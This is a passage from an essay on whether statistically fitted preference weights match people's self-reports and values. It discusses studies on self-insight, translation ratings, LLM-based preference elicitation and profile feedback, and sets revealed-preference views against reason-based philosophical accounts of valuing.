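| Study | Correlation, reported and fitted weights | Without people who used one attribute | Observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes. People did better than these experts expected and better than the observers, so they seem to know something about their choices that they couldn't have learned just by watching themselves choose. They were worse at describing their decision rule, which between 35% and 47% identified correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

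The conditions in these experiments favoured self-knowledge. The researchers listed the nine attributes, told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked for the weights right after the last choice. An annotator reading two long replies gets no such list. The stockings result is compatible with these correlations because shoppers were influenced by something that wouldn't have been on anyone's list.

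A person can accurately report how much an attribute influenced her choices without approving of that influence. For example, she may correctly report that the kitchen decided most of her choices between homes and wish that she had paid more attention to the commute. Her report would match her fitted weights, but both would differ from what she thinks matters in a home.

### When reports and weights disagree

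Zouhar and colleagues compared fitted weights with what raters said mattered to them, in a setting closer to chatbot evaluation. Their raters scored each translation from 0 to 6 on spelling, terminology, grammar, meaning, style and pragmatics (how well it suits its readers and context), and gave an overall score. A linear regression on the six scores predicted a sentence's overall score with a correlation of 0.93. Spelling and meaning had the largest coefficients, and terminology and style had the smallest. In a questionnaire afterwards, the raters said that meaning, style and pragmatics had mattered most to them.

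The questionnaire confirms the coefficients for meaning but not for style, which is among the most important categories in one list and among the least important in the other. Zouhar and colleagues nonetheless write that the questionnaire confirms the coefficients.

Both lists could still be right. Spelling mistakes were rare, so a rater thinking back over months of work may hardly remember them, even though each one lowered the overall score a lot. The low coefficient for style may come from overlap with other categories, because on its own, style was one of the two categories that correlated most strongly with the overall score. Zouhar and colleagues also caution in a footnote that the overall score may really depend on something they didn't measure.

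Other researchers have used this kind of disagreement as evidence against what people say. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that learns which news articles a person wants to read. GPT-4 listed ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science. For five minutes, OPEN asked people to choose between pairs of options with two features each. It picked the question whose answer it expected to be most informative, and after every answer it updated its estimate of the weight the person gave each of the ten features. It then predicted the person's choices in 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, from their headlines and opening lines. Each version of the system had about 40 users.

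Handa and colleagues also had users rank the ten features by importance, and turned the rankings into weights with simple formulas. OPEN's learned weights predicted choices better than these weights did. They concluded that users' self-reported rankings "are not a good indicator of their actual preferences" and that people find weights much harder to specify than rankings.

Some of the gap comes from comparing weights with ranks. A ranking doesn't show whether the first feature matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much. It also can't easily show dislike, because someone who avoids celebrity news can put it last, but then it looks the same as a topic he feels neutral about. Handa and colleagues also found that OPEN's predictions got worse when they kept its ranking of the features but removed the weights. Morris and colleagues asked for numerical weights instead of ranks and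 got much better agreement, although their attributes and choices were also different.

The phrase "actual preferences" assumes that people's choices show what they value, but the test measures only which headline a person picks in a survey. Suppose a user ranks foreign affairs first and celebrity news last, then picks the celebrity story in most pairs. OPEN's weights will predict his choices, but his ranking won't. He may have been wrong about himself, or he may have described the reader he wants to be and then given in to temptation. A test that counts correct predictions will favour the learned weights in both cases, so it can't show whether the weights or his ranking are closer to what he values.

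### Showing people what a model inferred

Researchers can combine a model's weights with people's reports instead of choosing between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues did so in *From Weights to Words*, which cites the inversion problem as one of its starting points. Their model used ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas, including moral integrity, privacy and tradition, and ten for films, including humour and emotional depth. For wines and chatbot replies, they used 15 dimensions each but didn't run an experiment with people.

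A language model condensed its reasons for picking each option into ten dimensions. It then judged pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these judgements into scores. For each dimension, a regression found the direction in a text embedding that best matched the scores, so the model could score any new option on all ten dimensions.

The researchers pre-registered two experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the first, 450 participants chose which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". In the second, 449 participants chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices. A third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. The others also saw three statements after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity."

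The software based the statements on the choice the person had just made. It found the three dimensions on which the two options differed most and converted the chosen option's lead on each into one of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". Someone who picked a violent comedy over a quiet drama might read that she loves action, although she had picked it for the jokes. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its level. These edits let people say which differences mattered to them.

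The fitting procedure then searched for weights that predicted the person's choices without moving too far from their answers about the statements. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each of a person's choices from their other choices. Participants also compared two profiles of themselves, each from a different model, and rated the accuracy of one prediction from each model. Positive numbers in the table favour the model with named dimensions in the groups that only made choices, and the model with feedback in the other groups.

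| Experiment and group | People | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the profile | Difference in prediction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | not tested | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | 151 | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | not tested | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
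| Films, change the level | 146 | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the choices-only groups, the named dimensions predicted choices much better than ten random directions in the embedding, which is good evidence that they capture some of what influences people's choices. In the other groups, both models used the named dimensions, but only one used the feedback. Feedback helped most when the models had seen only a few choices, and their accuracy converged as the number of choices approached 20.

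All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the −0.7. People who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback, though it predicted their choices no better. Wojtowicz and colleagues themselves note that accuracy and endorsement differed.

The separation is wider than the table suggests, because the accuracy figures come from a later analysis that tuned how strongly the feedback should count. During the experiments, participants judged profiles and predictions that the software produced with fixed settings. At those settings, feedback improved accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. So in three of the four feedback groups, people preferred profiles from models that were not reliably better at predicting their choices.

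### What an endorsement proves

People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, presented it as individual, and asked them to rate how well it described them. The average rating was about 4.3 out of 5.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' design protects against part of this problem, because participants compared two profiles in the same format. If participants simply accepted any plausible profile, they should not have preferred one over the other. But the profile they preferred included corrections they had made a few minutes earlier. They may have recognised their own answers and wanted to be consistent with them, whether or not those answers were right.

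The wording of the dimensions may matter too. One end of the moral integrity scale describes people who value ethical behaviour, and the other describes actions that may compromise personal ethics "for convenience or gain". Few people would remove a statement that they value moral integrity. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for the edited profile was about twice as strong for films, where people have less pride to protect. The researchers think people may find it easier to put their taste in films into words.

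Corrections are probably better evidence than acceptances. Leaving a statement alone takes no thought, particularly in the group where the software had already selected a level. A person who changes "love" to "indifferent" has rejected a suggestion and given the researcher information that the choice didn't provide.

A stricter test would ask people to pick their own profile from a set that includes other people's. A flattering but generic profile would fail this test because it would fit everybody. Reilly and Doherty (1992) did something similar in *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* and found that people could often recognise their own fitted weights, which suggests more self-knowledge than the early studies found. Picking the right profile would still show only that people recognise how they choose.

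The two experiments also asked different kinds of question. Asking which film someone wants to watch right now measures a passing preference, and the weights might be different on another evening. Asking which action is more ethical is closer to asking about values. Adding "or understandable" weakens the question, though, because people can understand an action they think is wrong. The software's statements used the verb "value" for one of the five levels in the dilemmas, so a single choice could lead it to tell a person that she values privacy.

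It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to chatbots. The named dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between options for dilemmas and films but only 6% for chatbot replies, where they also overlapped more.

### Is a stable, endorsed weight a value?

Almost anyone would agree that some weights don't show what people value. The Facebook users' tendency to skip posts by friends of another race, for example, was predictable but conflicted with what they said they wanted. It is harder to judge a weight that predicts a person's choices in many situations, stays the same over months, and describes something the person agrees he cares about.

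One view is that no evidence about a value is better than such a weight. Economists who follow Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference focus on what people do, because actions are observable and it is easy to claim a value without acting on it. If someone says she values honesty but always picks the flattering reply, we have a reason to doubt her. People also judge one another's values mostly by watching what they do over time, and these judgments are often right.

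This view doesn't have to treat every predictive weight as a value. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay about statistical models, proposes a stricter standard, under which an estimate must support good predictions both on familiar data and in a wide variety of new situations, including ones where somebody has intervened. In the thoroughness example, the weight on length would fail this standard because it disappears when people get better information.

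The other view is that valuing something involves having reasons for it. The philosopher Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), separated what people value from what they merely want. One of his examples is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends he would defend in a cool moment as part of a good life. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes valuing something as taking oneself to have reasons to respond to it in certain ways. A coefficient shows how strongly an attribute affects people's choices, but not their reasons.

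Suppose two annotators each have a weight of 0.3 on politeness and agree that politeness matters to them. One thinks everybody deserves courtesy. The other works in customer service and has learned that rude messages bring complaints. They make similar choices in the dataset, but would probably disagree about a chatbot that is rude to someone who will never complain. A defender of weights can fairly reply that the dataset should include such cases, and that the two annotators' weights would then differ. But somebody has to think of the right case first, and here the annotators' reasons suggested it.

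Another difficulty is that reflection can change the weights. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025) starts from a dilemma in behavioural economics. People make mistakes even in very important decisions, so leaving their choices alone leaves the mistakes in place. But people also want different things, and steering everyone towards the same option assumes that it is good for all of them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose using algorithms as thought partners to help each person get closer to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the point at which a person has revised their principles and particular judgements so that they fit together.

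Suppose a man's weight on a confident tone has been 0.3 for a year, and he says he likes a straight answer. He then learns that the confident replies he chose were wrong as often as the hesitant ones, and after he thinks it over, the weight drops to zero. Those who rely on weights would say that the new weight is better evidence of what he values, and that the same method found both. Critics would ask why it is better, since the old weight was also stable, predictive and endorsed, and the new one has been tested for less time. The main reason to trust the new weight is that he changed his mind because he learned something relevant, and this information is not in either weight.
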